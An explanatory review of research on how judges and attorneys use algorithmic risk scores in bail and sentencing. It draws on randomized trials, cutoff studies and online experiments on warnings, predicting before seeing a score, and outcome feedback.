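Even with the report in front of them, the judges rejected about 72 percent of the recommendations to release someone without cash bail. Some may have relied on the officer's account, and others may have set bail out of habit.

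Releasing more people had no clear effect on crime. About 16 percent of people were rearrested within two years without the PSA and 17 percent with it, if we weight the paper's rearrest rates by the size of each group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about half a percentage point lower with the PSA to a little over 2 points higher.

The PSA changed the overall harshness of decisions in Utah but not in Dane County, probably because of how the recommendations compared with what judges were already doing. Utah's judges were much stricter than the recommendations, so following them more often nearly always meant releasing someone. In Dane County, following the recommendations would have made some decisions harsher and others more lenient. The same tool, with the same influence on judges, can therefore raise, lower or barely change the number of people who have to pay bail,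 depending on the local grid and on judges' earlier decisions.

With the PSA, Utah's judges agreed with the recommendation in about 48 percent of cases and Dane County's court in about 75 percent. The PSA had raised agreement by about 6 points in each place, which was around 10 percent of the disagreements it could have resolved in Utah and 19 percent in Dane County. If attorneys were reducing the score's influence on judges, one would expect the opposite pattern, though the two court systems differ in many other ways.

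### Does showing scores in half the cases give the right answer?

Both trials gave judges the PSA in only about half of their cases, while a court that adopts the tool would provide it in nearly all of them. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this could distort the results. Trials like these assume that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. But judges like to be consistent, so a judge who has scores for only half of the defendants may ignore them in order to treat everyone the same way. The same judge might rely on the scores much more if they were always available.

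That would make the trials understate the effect of full adoption. The commissioner's growing ability to guess the scores he hadn't seen would do the same, because it made the two groups more alike. But Raji and Liu also model two ways the trials could overstate the effect. Judges may respond less when a tool labels too many people high risk, because they have a limited capacity to act on warnings. They may also lose trust in the tool as they see more of its mistakes. Full adoption would expose them to more high-risk labels and more mistakes.

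These are mathematical models, not observations of judges. Researchers could test them by giving some judges the PSA in, for example, a quarter of their cases and others in three-quarters. Studies of courts that adopted a tool for everyone avoid the problem, but researchers then have to find a comparison group without random assignment.

### Virginia: a checkbox at sentencing

Virginia adopted a risk score statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses. Lawmakers wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, so officials set a cutoff that identified the quarter with the lowest scores. The cover sheet that judges receive before sentencing marks these people as "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" with a checked box under the guideline sentence. The score is on a later page.

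Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response but often departed from the recommendations. In their 2019 working paper, people who scored just low enough for the checked box were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who scored just too high, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly the same, so the recommendation probably caused most of this difference.

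A checked box also made it easier for judges to be lenient. Virginia's judges must justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but when the box is checked, diversion counts as within them. Some judges may already have wanted to divert these people and welcomed the permission. Even so, fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing eligible offenders, before and after the change, with offenders the tool did not cover, such as people convicted of burglary. In their online appendix (2023), they estimate that the chance of incarceration changed by about 1 point from a base of 79 percent, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.7 to 2.7. The average sentence, about nine months, hardly changed. Higher sentences for some people apparently offset lower sentences for others.

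A further test in the appendix supports this. The researchers predicted risk scores for people sentenced before the tool existed, then compared how closely sentences followed risk before and after its adoption. The relationship was about a quarter stronger afterward. The courts had shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high scores, without reducing total punishment and with no detectable fall in reoffending.

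The way judges treat young defendants is one reason that reoffending did not fall. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After adoption, judges became somewhat harsher toward the young, but much less than they would have been by following the tool. Compared with older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences rose by 12 percent. The researchers estimate that these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 percent if judges had always followed the recommendations.

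The tool was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579. A more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built from a wider set of facts reached only 0.591. Prediction was difficult partly because the tool covered a fairly uniform group, which is harder to rank by risk than a mix of shoplifters and murderers. Judges appeared to use the scores less as the years passed. This is the opposite of growing automation bias, and it may have been a sensible response to experience with such a weak tool.

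The 2019 paper describes the changes as judges' decisions, but acknowledges that prosecutors play a large role. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the score while they negotiate. If a low score leads a prosecutor to offer probation, the judge may only be approving the deal.

### Sex offenders and political cover

Virginia also introduced a separate risk score for people convicted of sex offenses. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentence range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and a low score changed nothing. Offenders just above a cutoff got sentences 34 percent longer than those just below it. But even though the score could only make recommendations harsher, incarceration rates and sentences for sex offenders fell overall.

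Stevenson and Doleac's "Willie Horton hypothesis", named after an offender featured in 1980s political attack ads, is that the score gave judges political protection. A judge's career can suffer if someone they release commits a terrible crime, but rarely suffers if they jail someone harmless, so being able to point to a low score makes release less risky for the judge. Judges may also have concluded that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had assumed. However, the score ranks offenders without giving a probability, so judges can learn little from it about the group as a whole.

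### Kentucky: new recommendations for the same scores

A change in Kentucky's bail rules allowed a closer test of this idea. Judges there already received each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, the state began adding a recommendation against money bail when that risk was low or moderate. The predictions did not change, so a judge who used the tool only for information learned nothing new about any defendant.

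Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that algorithmic recommendations made judges 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail, an increase of around 50 percent. The comparison group was defendants with high scores, for whom the recommendation did not change.

Albright also looked at defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Other things besides the recommendation changed at that line, so she measured how much the gap between people just below and just above it changed after June 2011. This also gave an increase of about 50 percent, so the recommendation mattered even for defendants with nearly the same risk scores.

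Her explanation is that a recommendation changes who takes the blame. In a simple version of her model, a judge releases someone without money bail if

p × M < K

Here p is the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct, M is the judge's loss if it happens, and K is the loss from keeping the person in jail. Suppose p is 0.3, M is 10 and K is 2. The expected loss from release is 3, which is more than K, so the judge sets bail. If a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, M might fall to 6. The expected loss from release is then 1.8, so the judge releases the same defendant without changing the estimate of risk.

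If Albright is right, a recommendation can strongly influence a judge without any automation bias or anchoring. The judge might check the record carefully, reach an independent estimate and still decide differently than they would have without the recommendation. Better training in how to read scores would not prevent this.

Her results fit the blame explanation but do not establish it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it was the easiest choice, or because they took it as a statement of what lawmakers wanted. Either reason would also lead to more lenient decisions without new information about risk. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing judges who are about to retire with judges who face an election. If blame is the main reason, the retiring judges should respond less because they have no career left to protect.

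The new recommendations also widened the gap in lenient bail between white and Black defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political protection in more racially mixed places. Local legal culture could also explain the pattern.

Megan Stevenson had reached a similar conclusion about geography in 2018, in the first study of the same reform. According to Albright, Stevenson followed bail decisions over time and looked for an abrupt shift when the law changed. That method shows how a reform worked out in practice, but it cannot separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the accompanying prediction.

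The Virginia courts that responded most to risk scores also treated Black and white defendants less equally after adoption. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more willing to overlook a high score for a white defendant. There was no detectable change in this disparity in the state as a whole.

Bo Cowgill studied pretrial decisions by comparing defendants just above and just below COMPAS's thresholds. This comparison can't show whether a court jails more people with COMPAS than it would without it, because all the defendants compared have scores.

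### Why simple before-and-after studies look more impressive

Most courts that adopt a risk tool do not run a randomized trial or use a cutoff that would let researchers estimate the tool's effect. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies in 2019 and found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending, both statistically significant.

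The reduction in incarceration is substantial, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small. If a court had been incarcerating 50 percent of defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean a drop to 39 percent. By the same arithmetic, a reoffending rate of 30 percent would fall to about 27 percent. If these figures were reliable, risk tools would be among the more successful reforms in criminal justice.

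Findings about what happens when courts introduce risk scores probably aren't reliable. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and rated the strength of the evidence as low. A common problem is that courts tend to make other changes when they adopt risk tools. Around the time of its trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), Dane County shortened the wait for a first hearing, tested defendants for drugs less often, sent more text reminders about court dates, and issued more citations instead of arrests. A study that compared the county before and after would have attributed the effects of all these changes to the PSA. The trial compared defendants who went through the same reformed system, and found no change in outcomes.

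### Is there evidence of over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on automated systems or treat them as mental shortcuts. They cite the null result in Dane County, the high rate of overrides, and the declining use of scores in Virginia. They think this evidence should calm fears that the technology is causing automation bias.

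Judges do not simply defer to the tools. Utah's judges, working alone at a screen, rejected nearly three-quarters of the recommendations for release, and Virginia's judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended. But a small average effect is weak evidence against over-reliance, because the average includes many cases in which the score was unlikely to change the decision.

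| Court | Effect on the people most exposed | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, first year | Cash bail up 8 points where recommended | Cash bail up 0.4 points |
| Utah | Release up 8 points where recommended | Release up 5 points |
| Virginia, nonviolent offenses | Sentences 23% shorter just inside the cutoff | Almost no change |
| Kentucky | Lenient bail up about 50% near the cutoff | Also up about 50% for all low and moderate scores |

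Suppose the charge and the record determine the decision in 80 of every 100 cases, and the score changes the decision in 5 of the other 20. The average effect is then at most 5 percentage points, and smaller if some changes offset others. But among defendants whose cases could have gone either way, the score changes the decision for one in four.

The average across courts can be just as misleading. In both Virginia and Kentucky, some courts responded strongly to the scores and others barely responded, so a small average effect can hide a large effect on defendants in the responsive courts. The Dane County trial provides little evidence about how much commissioners vary, because a single commissioner heard most of the cases.

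None of this proves over-reliance either, because these studies measure how much decisions changed but not how much change the score's accuracy justified. There are some grounds for suspecting it. Danser and colleagues think the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, yet 13 in every 100 people lost a signature bond because of a score of 5 for new arrests. In Virginia, people on either side of the cutoff had almost the same risk, so judges who cared only about risk would have had no reason to treat them so differently. But the guidelines encouraged different treatment, so the judges may have been following official policy rather than trusting the score too much.

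None of these studies tested how judges respond to wrong scores. The trials in Dane County and Utah varied whether judges saw a correctly calculated score, and the Virginia and Kentucky studies relied on cutoffs and policy changes. The closest evidence from real decisions still comes from the calculation errors in Maryland's sentencing forms and the computer glitch in Allegheny County.

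## Why do judges and attorneys depart from scores, and are they right to?

Some judges depart from a risk score because they know something about the defendant that the score leaves out. Others have goals besides reducing risk, and some never look at the score. Researchers estimated that about nine in ten judges in one large city did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. Attorneys can be just as resistant. Public defenders hardly used software that predicted sentences better than they did. But a judge who rejects most recommendations may still be influenced by them.

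### What a judge knows and a score leaves out

The PSA uses nine recorded facts. A judge might also learn that a defendant missed court because he was in the hospital, that he has just started drug treatment, or that he threatened a witness. If facts like these predict what the defendant will do, a judge who considers them along with the score should make better decisions than one who relies on the score alone.

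The same judge also notices things that predict very little, and adjusting scores for them can make predictions much worse. Suppose a score's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a judge adjusts each score up or down by 15 points for reasons unrelated to risk. The standard deviation of the judge's errors is then √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points, even though the judge knows more about each defendant than the tool does.

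Whether overrides help therefore depends on whether judges can tell useful facts from useless ones. This is hard to check because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released.

### Grading judges against the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation, and they usually decided from the report alone, before speaking to the defendant or either attorney.

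For each judge, the researchers calculated how many of the people released later missed court or were arrested. A lenient judge releases riskier people, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the tool but agrees about who is riskier would do exactly as well as the tool in this comparison.

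The 80 defendants the tool would release would include some the judge had jailed. To estimate what those people would have done if released, the researchers relied on the judges' rotating shifts, which made it largely chance which judge a defendant got. All the judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone with a low score.

For defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released people who missed court or were arrested. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate what that share would have been if everyone in the group had been released, including the people whom stricter judges jailed. Repeating this for a range of scores gave them the tool's expected results at every judge's release rate.

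Without random assignment, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant.

### Nine judges in ten did worse

The judges often overrode the tool. They released 54 percent of the people it recommended detaining, and 12 percent of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail. The tool recommended release for most people, so harsh overrides were slightly more common than lenient ones, at about 10 and 8 in every 100 cases.

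Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool (standard error 6 points). On average, the share of released people who missed court or were arrested was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15 percent. They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though this figure is much less certain (standard error 14 points).

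The tool was only slightly better than chance, which helps explain how trained judges could do worse than chance. Among the defendants it recommended releasing, an estimated 13.8 percent would have missed court or been arrested, compared with 14.7 percent of all defendants. A judge who added even a little noise could lose that advantage.

About 15.9 percent of the people the judges released missed court or were arrested, which is higher than the estimated rate for everyone. These figures imply a rate of only about 9 percent for the people who stayed in jail, but the margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky. There is no sign that the people who stayed in jail were riskier.

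Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have released everyone and had a lower rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among those released. The number of incidents would still have risen, because more people would have been free. For every 100 defendants, 17 more would have gone home, and one or two more would have missed court or been arrested.

### Is the comparison fair to the judges?

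Judges might reasonably care more about preventing violence than about preventing missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. The result was similar when the researchers relied less on extrapolation, with at least 87 percent of judges doing worse.

The law in this city also helps the comparison, because it allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, not punishment, when deciding on release. Researchers could not evaluate sentencing decisions this way, because judges may properly consider blame as well as risk when they sentence someone.

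Cash bail is a more serious complication. The study counts defendants as detained if they couldn't pay, so some "overrides" happened because a defendant had no money, even if the judge expected him to go home. Ability to pay is probably only weakly related to risk, and the weaker judges did particularly badly when they used cash bail. Part of what looks like bad prediction by judges may therefore come from making release depend on money. Judges still choose to set bail, so the result remains a criticism of those decisions.

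The finding that 10 percent of judges beat the tool is less certain than the finding that most did not. Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, and given the standard error, the true number could be anywhere from almost none to more than a dozen. But the differences between judges weren't just luck. After allowing for statistical noise, judges' results in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their results in the second half.

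### What the better judges did

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The misconduct rate among people released by the stronger judges was 1.5 points lower than it would have been under the tool, while the rate among people released by the weaker judges was 3.5 points higher.

Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. The stronger judges were therefore better at choosing when to depart from the tool, rather than more likely to follow it. Guo and colleagues found this skill lacking in their law school test experiment.

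The stronger and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used facts that the tool ignored. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or had an out-of-state address, although these facts were weak predictors of misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people whose pretrial officer had noted a warning such as a threat to a victim, even though these facts did predict misconduct.

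The researchers also built a formula for each group of judges that imitated the group's usual decisions, using only the facts available to the tool. The two formulas performed almost identically. The stronger judges did better than their formula, but the weaker judges would have made better decisions by following theirs in every case.

The groups also used different conditions of release for people with the same risk scores.

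| Condition of release | Stronger judges compared with weaker judges |
|---|---|
| Cash bail | 9.9 points less often |
| Drug or alcohol conditions | 9.3 points more often |
| No contact with the victim | 7.2 points more often |
| Pretrial supervision | 12.8 points more often |

Treatment or supervision may also explain the stronger judges' results. If it makes people less likely to be arrested, these judges may have changed what defendants did instead of predicting it better. A court could then get some of the same benefit by offering more treatment, even if its judges' predictions didn't improve.

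Judges released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, and misconduct among those released hardly changed. The release rate fell by 10 points for nonwhite defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

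The release rate fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and rose by 0.2 points among the stronger ones. This difference is only suggestive, because it falls just short of statistical significance by a simple test (p = 0.06), but it fits the pattern of weaker judges reacting to things unrelated to the defendant.

In a survey that only 28 judges answered, the stronger judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographics such as race. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict who was in the stronger group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but the researchers tested several characteristics, so one could easily have reached significance by chance.

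### Catching a wrong input

The child-welfare workers whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied seem to have used their discretion better than the bail judges, since they caught many of the false scores that the computer glitch produced. But the glitch had corrupted the records behind the scores, so workers could look up the correct information. The bail judges mostly saw correctly calculated scores and disagreed with the predictions, which nobody could check in advance. An override is much more likely to be right when a judge finds that the defendant's record includes another person's missed court date than when the judge has only a bad feeling about the defendant.

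Overrides can also make decisions fairer or less fair. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who found that child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania reduced their tool's gap between Black and white children by adjusting for its limitations. In Kentucky, overrides widened the racial gap. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges treated white and nonwhite defendants of equal risk more equally than the tool would have. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer than it, so courts there did not face a simple choice between accuracy and fairness.

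### A tool that judges ignored

These studies concern people who saw a score and disagreed with it, while Pruss's own study is about judges who barely noticed they had a tool. She interviewed 23 people, including 15 criminal judges in five counties, about Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. The state introduced it in July 2020 to help judges find people who could serve an alternative to prison.

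The tool adds up points for facts such as age and prior convictions to give a score from 0 to 18, but judges never see the score. For both low scores (the safest defendants) and high scores (the riskiest), a small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", meaning the judge should consider ordering a presentence report. For scores in the middle, the box reads "NA".

Judges called the tool "useless" and "a waste of time". Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it affecting their decision to order a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form. Another didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

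Researchers usually attribute this kind of behavior to distrust of algorithms or fear that machines will take over people's work. Pruss found some of both. About half the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and one said at the start of the interview that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most judges wanted more data at sentencing, and some who were enthusiastic about other risk tools ignored this one too.

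She attributes the neglect to how the state designed and introduced the tool. Lawmakers had required such a tool in 2010, and from 2017 to 2019 the state's sentencing commission received more than 100 public statements about it, nearly all hostile. The commission responded by removing the most controversial parts, including the scores, until the tool did nothing except suggest a report.

Judges already had fixed habits about ordering reports. Some ordered them in every trial case and others almost never did, partly because their contents varied by county. In Philadelphia and Allegheny County, the reports contained information a judge could get by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to leave someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

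The commission's training plans fell through when the pandemic began. Pruss doubts that training would have worked well anyway, because one judge was attending an online training session in the background during their interview.

Only 17 percent of the invited judges took part, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most. People also don't always describe their own behavior accurately. However, the commission's data support the judges' accounts, because judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the tool arrived.

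Her explanation fits this tool well, but it may not explain why scores have modest effects elsewhere. Some Pennsylvania counties put a much more detailed risk assessment in their presentence reports. Judges there liked it better but said the reports never dramatically changed their minds about a sentence.

Pruss concludes that Pennsylvania spent a decade and a lot of money on a risk tool that had no effect, and she sees this as part of a case for abolishing such tools. Her argument is strong against Pennsylvania's tool but weaker against the PSA in Utah, which raised releases without cash bail by about 5 points.

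The Pennsylvania study is limited evidence about automation bias. People can't over-rely on a tool they don't read, and the study doesn't show how they would respond to a prominent score. Pruss notes that *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found large differences within one state, Virginia, in judges' attitudes toward risk assessment and in whether and how they followed it.

### Defenders who left better predictions unused

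Attorneys can also ignore a tool that would help them. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. Such a prediction could matter greatly in plea bargaining. If a prosecutor offers 18 months, a defender who expects 12 months without the deal would probably advise the client to reject it, while one who expects 36 months would probably advise accepting it.

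The defenders had expressed strong interest in the software beforehand. The researchers quizzed them on predicting sentences, and tests showed that the software was more accurate than they were. But the defenders used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences, which was the purpose of the experiment.

In interviews, defenders doubted that the software would help enough to justify changing how they worked. Some also distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had about the case. Others raised ethical problems with its design. For example, if judges in a county punish Black defendants more harshly, software that uses race might predict sentences more accurately, but a defender may not want to base advice on those predictions.

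The complaint about missing information doesn't justify ignoring the software, because the software's measured accuracy already reflects the errors caused by leaving that information out. If neither the defender's predictions nor the software's are systematically too high or too low, a defender who predicts less accurately than the software should move more than halfway toward its prediction, according to the formula for combining two estimates with correlated errors. The defender's extra knowledge is a reason not to move all the way.

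Using the tool also takes time, because defenders have to open another program, and a better prediction is of little use if it wouldn't change their advice. A defender who expects a sentence of 30 months might tell the client to accept an offer of 18 months even if the tool predicted 26. Busy defenders may have been right that checking every case wasn't worth the time, even if they were wrong about whether they or the tool predicted better.

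Other interviews suggest that public defenders have practical reasons to avoid AI. The 14 practitioners interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) mentioned cost, restrictive office rules, confidentiality and poor tools. They thought AI was most useful for searching large amounts of digital evidence and least suited to courtroom work and defense strategy, which depend on judgment and trust. Plea advice resembles the courtroom and strategy work. The 17 defenders interviewed for *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) also raised the risk of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. This problem doesn't arise in the same way with a program that only predicts a number.

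Defenders' reluctance to use prediction software is weak evidence of how they respond to risk scores in court. They had to choose to use the software, whereas Dane County gave attorneys the scores on a printout, so reluctance to use software would not have kept them from seeing the scores.

### Following a score when it suits

A judge may also understand a score, believe it and depart from it anyway. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges departed from recommendations in systematic ways, such as leniency toward young defendants, which suggests that they had goals besides preventing crime. A judge might agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison would be too harsh, and an override made for that reason is not a prediction error.

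Other motives, such as re-election, are harder to defend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

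This result is a problem for measuring automation bias by agreement with a tool. Judges followed the tool more before an election, more likely because they wanted to avoid blame for a defendant's crime, the motive Albright suggested for Kentucky's judges, than because they trusted the tool more for a few weeks. Fear of blame can therefore make a judge follow a recommendation or depart from it, depending on which choice is safer for the judge.

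A judge can also use a score to defend a decision made for other reasons. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large urban courts, found that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. If a judge cited every high score and never mentioned a low one, the court's records would seem to show that high scores lead to detention, even if the judge would have detained the same people anyway. The score might still do harm, because a number can make a harsh decision harder for the defense to challenge.

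Because the judge already knows what the score means, better training in how to read scores would do little to change this behavior, even though it might look like automation bias.

### Can a score that judges reject still influence them?

Judges who say they ignore the score may still be influenced by it. Most of the lawyers in the dice study called the number irrelevant, but it affected their sentences anyway.

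People may also notice one effect of a score and miss another. Green and Chen's participants could tell roughly how much a score had changed their predictions. But Government Technology reports that in the research on how scores shift people's priorities, participants did not seem to realize they were giving more importance to risk. A judge could correctly remember disagreeing with a score and not notice that it had made risk seem like the main issue in the case.

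Judges can override recommendations often and still be strongly influenced by them. The mid-Atlantic bail judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain someone, yet the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation changed from release to detention. If most of that drop came from the recommendation and not from the slightly higher risk, the recommendation changed the outcome for more than one in ten people near the cutoff.

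That drop was almost the same for the stronger and weaker judges. The stronger judges' skill at finding useful facts apparently didn't make them less responsive to the recommendation. The judges had no number to adjust, so they were probably not anchoring in the strict sense. They may have treated the recommendation as a default or worried about blame.

A score can directly influence anyone who sees it. The Pennsylvania judges came close to not seeing one, because the form showed them no number, and the commission's data show that their behavior didn't change. The public defenders never opened the predictions, so they couldn't anchor on them either.

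## Do warnings, timing and explanations reduce undue influence?

In experiments, written warnings and explanations have done little to change decisions, and the strongest warnings made people reject advice, especially good advice. Asking people to make their own prediction before they see a score improves accuracy slightly. The scores are often more accurate than people's own predictions, so a remedy that lowers reliance on all scores, not just the inaccurate ones, can make decisions worse.

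In the earlier example, the commissioner's best weight on the score was 0.8, which left him with an error of 8.9 points. If a warning leads him to believe that the score is no more accurate than he is, he will lower the weight to 0.5, and his error will rise to 11.2 points. Suppose instead that he is the more accurate one by the same margin. The best weight is then 0.2, and a warning that moves him from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts his error from 11.2 points to 8.9. A general warning can therefore reduce or increase his error, and he doesn't learn which scores are wrong in either case.

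### Written warnings

The cautions that *State v. Loomis* requires are general. From them, a judge learns that COMPAS has a secret formula and is based on group data, but not whether it has misjudged the particular defendant.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these cautions in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and used 50 past cases with records of whether the defendant reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the chance of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. In the earlier experiments, scores had similarly changed percentage estimates more easily than yes-or-no answers.

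The researchers then tried to make the warnings more effective. They rewrote them in plain language, added that machine predictions have low accuracy, and used more cases of violent crime. None of these changes made much difference. It also didn't matter whether people made an initial decision before seeing the machine's prediction or saw it from the start.

Paying people for correct answers and telling them the outcomes had a small, weakly significant effect. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, people became clearly less likely to follow the machine's advice. But this drop was larger when the advice was closer to the truth, so the warnings reduced the benefits of the advice more than the harms.

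These participants were not judges, and an experiment leaves out the defense attorney, who can quote the cautions in court to challenge a particular score. That argument may work better than the printed text. But a judge who finds the same five cautions in every presentence report may soon stop reading them.

### Predicting first

A person who has already made a prediction can compare the score with it. The hope is that they will notice when the score looks wrong, instead of basing their opinion on it.

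Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared this procedure with several others in March 2019. In the pretrial part of their experiment, 1,156 people each read about 40 defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested. Another 732 people estimated whether borrowers would default on loans. The researchers assigned people at random to one of six conditions:

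- no score
- the score beside the profile
- the score already filled in as the answer, which people could change
- a first prediction without the score, then a chance to revise it with the score
- the score with a list of the facts that had pushed it up or down
- the score, followed by the true outcome of each case

They graded predictions with the same reward formula as in their earlier experiment, in which 1 is perfect.

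| Condition | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score beside the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| First prediction, then score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score, then true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Making a prediction before seeing the score gave the best results in both tasks. Its advantage over showing the score alone was small but statistically significant (p = 0.041 for defendants and 0.019 for loans). Neither filling in the answer beforehand nor listing the facts behind the score significantly changed accuracy.

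Most of the benefit in the pretrial task came before people saw the score for the current case. Their first predictions averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw any scores. Seeing the score then raised the average only to 0.782. People had apparently learned from earlier scores which estimates were realistic, as the Dane County commissioner did.

This suggests a cheap way to use risk scores in training. A new judge could estimate the risk in 40 old cases, compare each estimate with the score, and then make better-calibrated estimates in court. But if the tool consistently overestimates the risk of some group, the judge would learn to overestimate it too.

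Having people predict before they see the score may also reduce the racial gap in how they respond to it. When the score was above the unaided estimate, people who saw it beside the profile gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. Among people who predicted first, the gap was 0.07. Part of this difference may come from how the weights were measured, because Green and Chen compared people who predicted first with their own first predictions and everyone else with the average of a separate group. On a second measure that avoids this problem, predictions relative to the score were 2.3 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants when people saw the score from the start, and 0.6 points higher when they predicted first.

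Other evidence on whether it helps to make an estimate before seeing the score is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy, while Agudo and colleagues found that people who judged guilt before seeing a wrong AI rating were right more often than those who saw it first. In court, a judge could easily glance at the printout first, so the clerk would have to hold it back until the judge had recorded an estimate.

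### Why feedback on outcomes backfired

In the pretrial task, telling people what each defendant went on to do removed nearly all the benefit of the score. The share of people who gave the same answer as the score fell from 43 percent on the first case to an average of 26 percent on later cases. Many moved toward extreme answers, and predictions of 0 percent became almost twice as common.

Each case has a yes-or-no outcome, so people seem to have started giving yes-or-no answers. That is a poor strategy under the reward formula. Suppose 30 percent of a group of defendants will miss court or be arrested. Someone who answers "30 percent" for each defendant earns 0.79 on average, while someone who answers "0 percent" earns 0.70, despite being exactly right about 70 percent of them.

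Courts that want to give judges feedback could avoid this by reporting results for groups, because a single outcome isn't a fair test of a percentage. For example, a judge might learn that 28 of the last 100 people released with a certain score missed court.

### Showing the score only when it might help

People did not learn when to trust the score in any of Green and Chen's conditions. In the pretrial task, they never relied on the score more in cases where it performed better, and in three of the five conditions with a score, they relied on it less in those cases. This is a hard test because nobody can know in advance which defendants with a 30 percent risk will fail. But the results give no sign that any of these formats steered people away from wrong scores in particular.

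Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, used a computer to decide when to show people the score. They reanalyzed the 2019 predictions and found that in 36 percent of cases, people's first predictions were closer to the outcome than the score was. In about a third of those cases, or roughly 12 of every 100 predictions, seeing the score made the prediction worse.

They trained a second program on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment. It used the defendant's record, the score and the person's first prediction to estimate whether the score would be closer to the truth than that prediction, and showed the score only if so. They then tested it on 1,096 people, who each assessed 50 defendants. The influence column runs from 0, when people ignored a score they saw, to 1, when they adopted it.

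| When people saw the score | Average reward | Influence of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | |
| Always, after a first prediction | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.79 |

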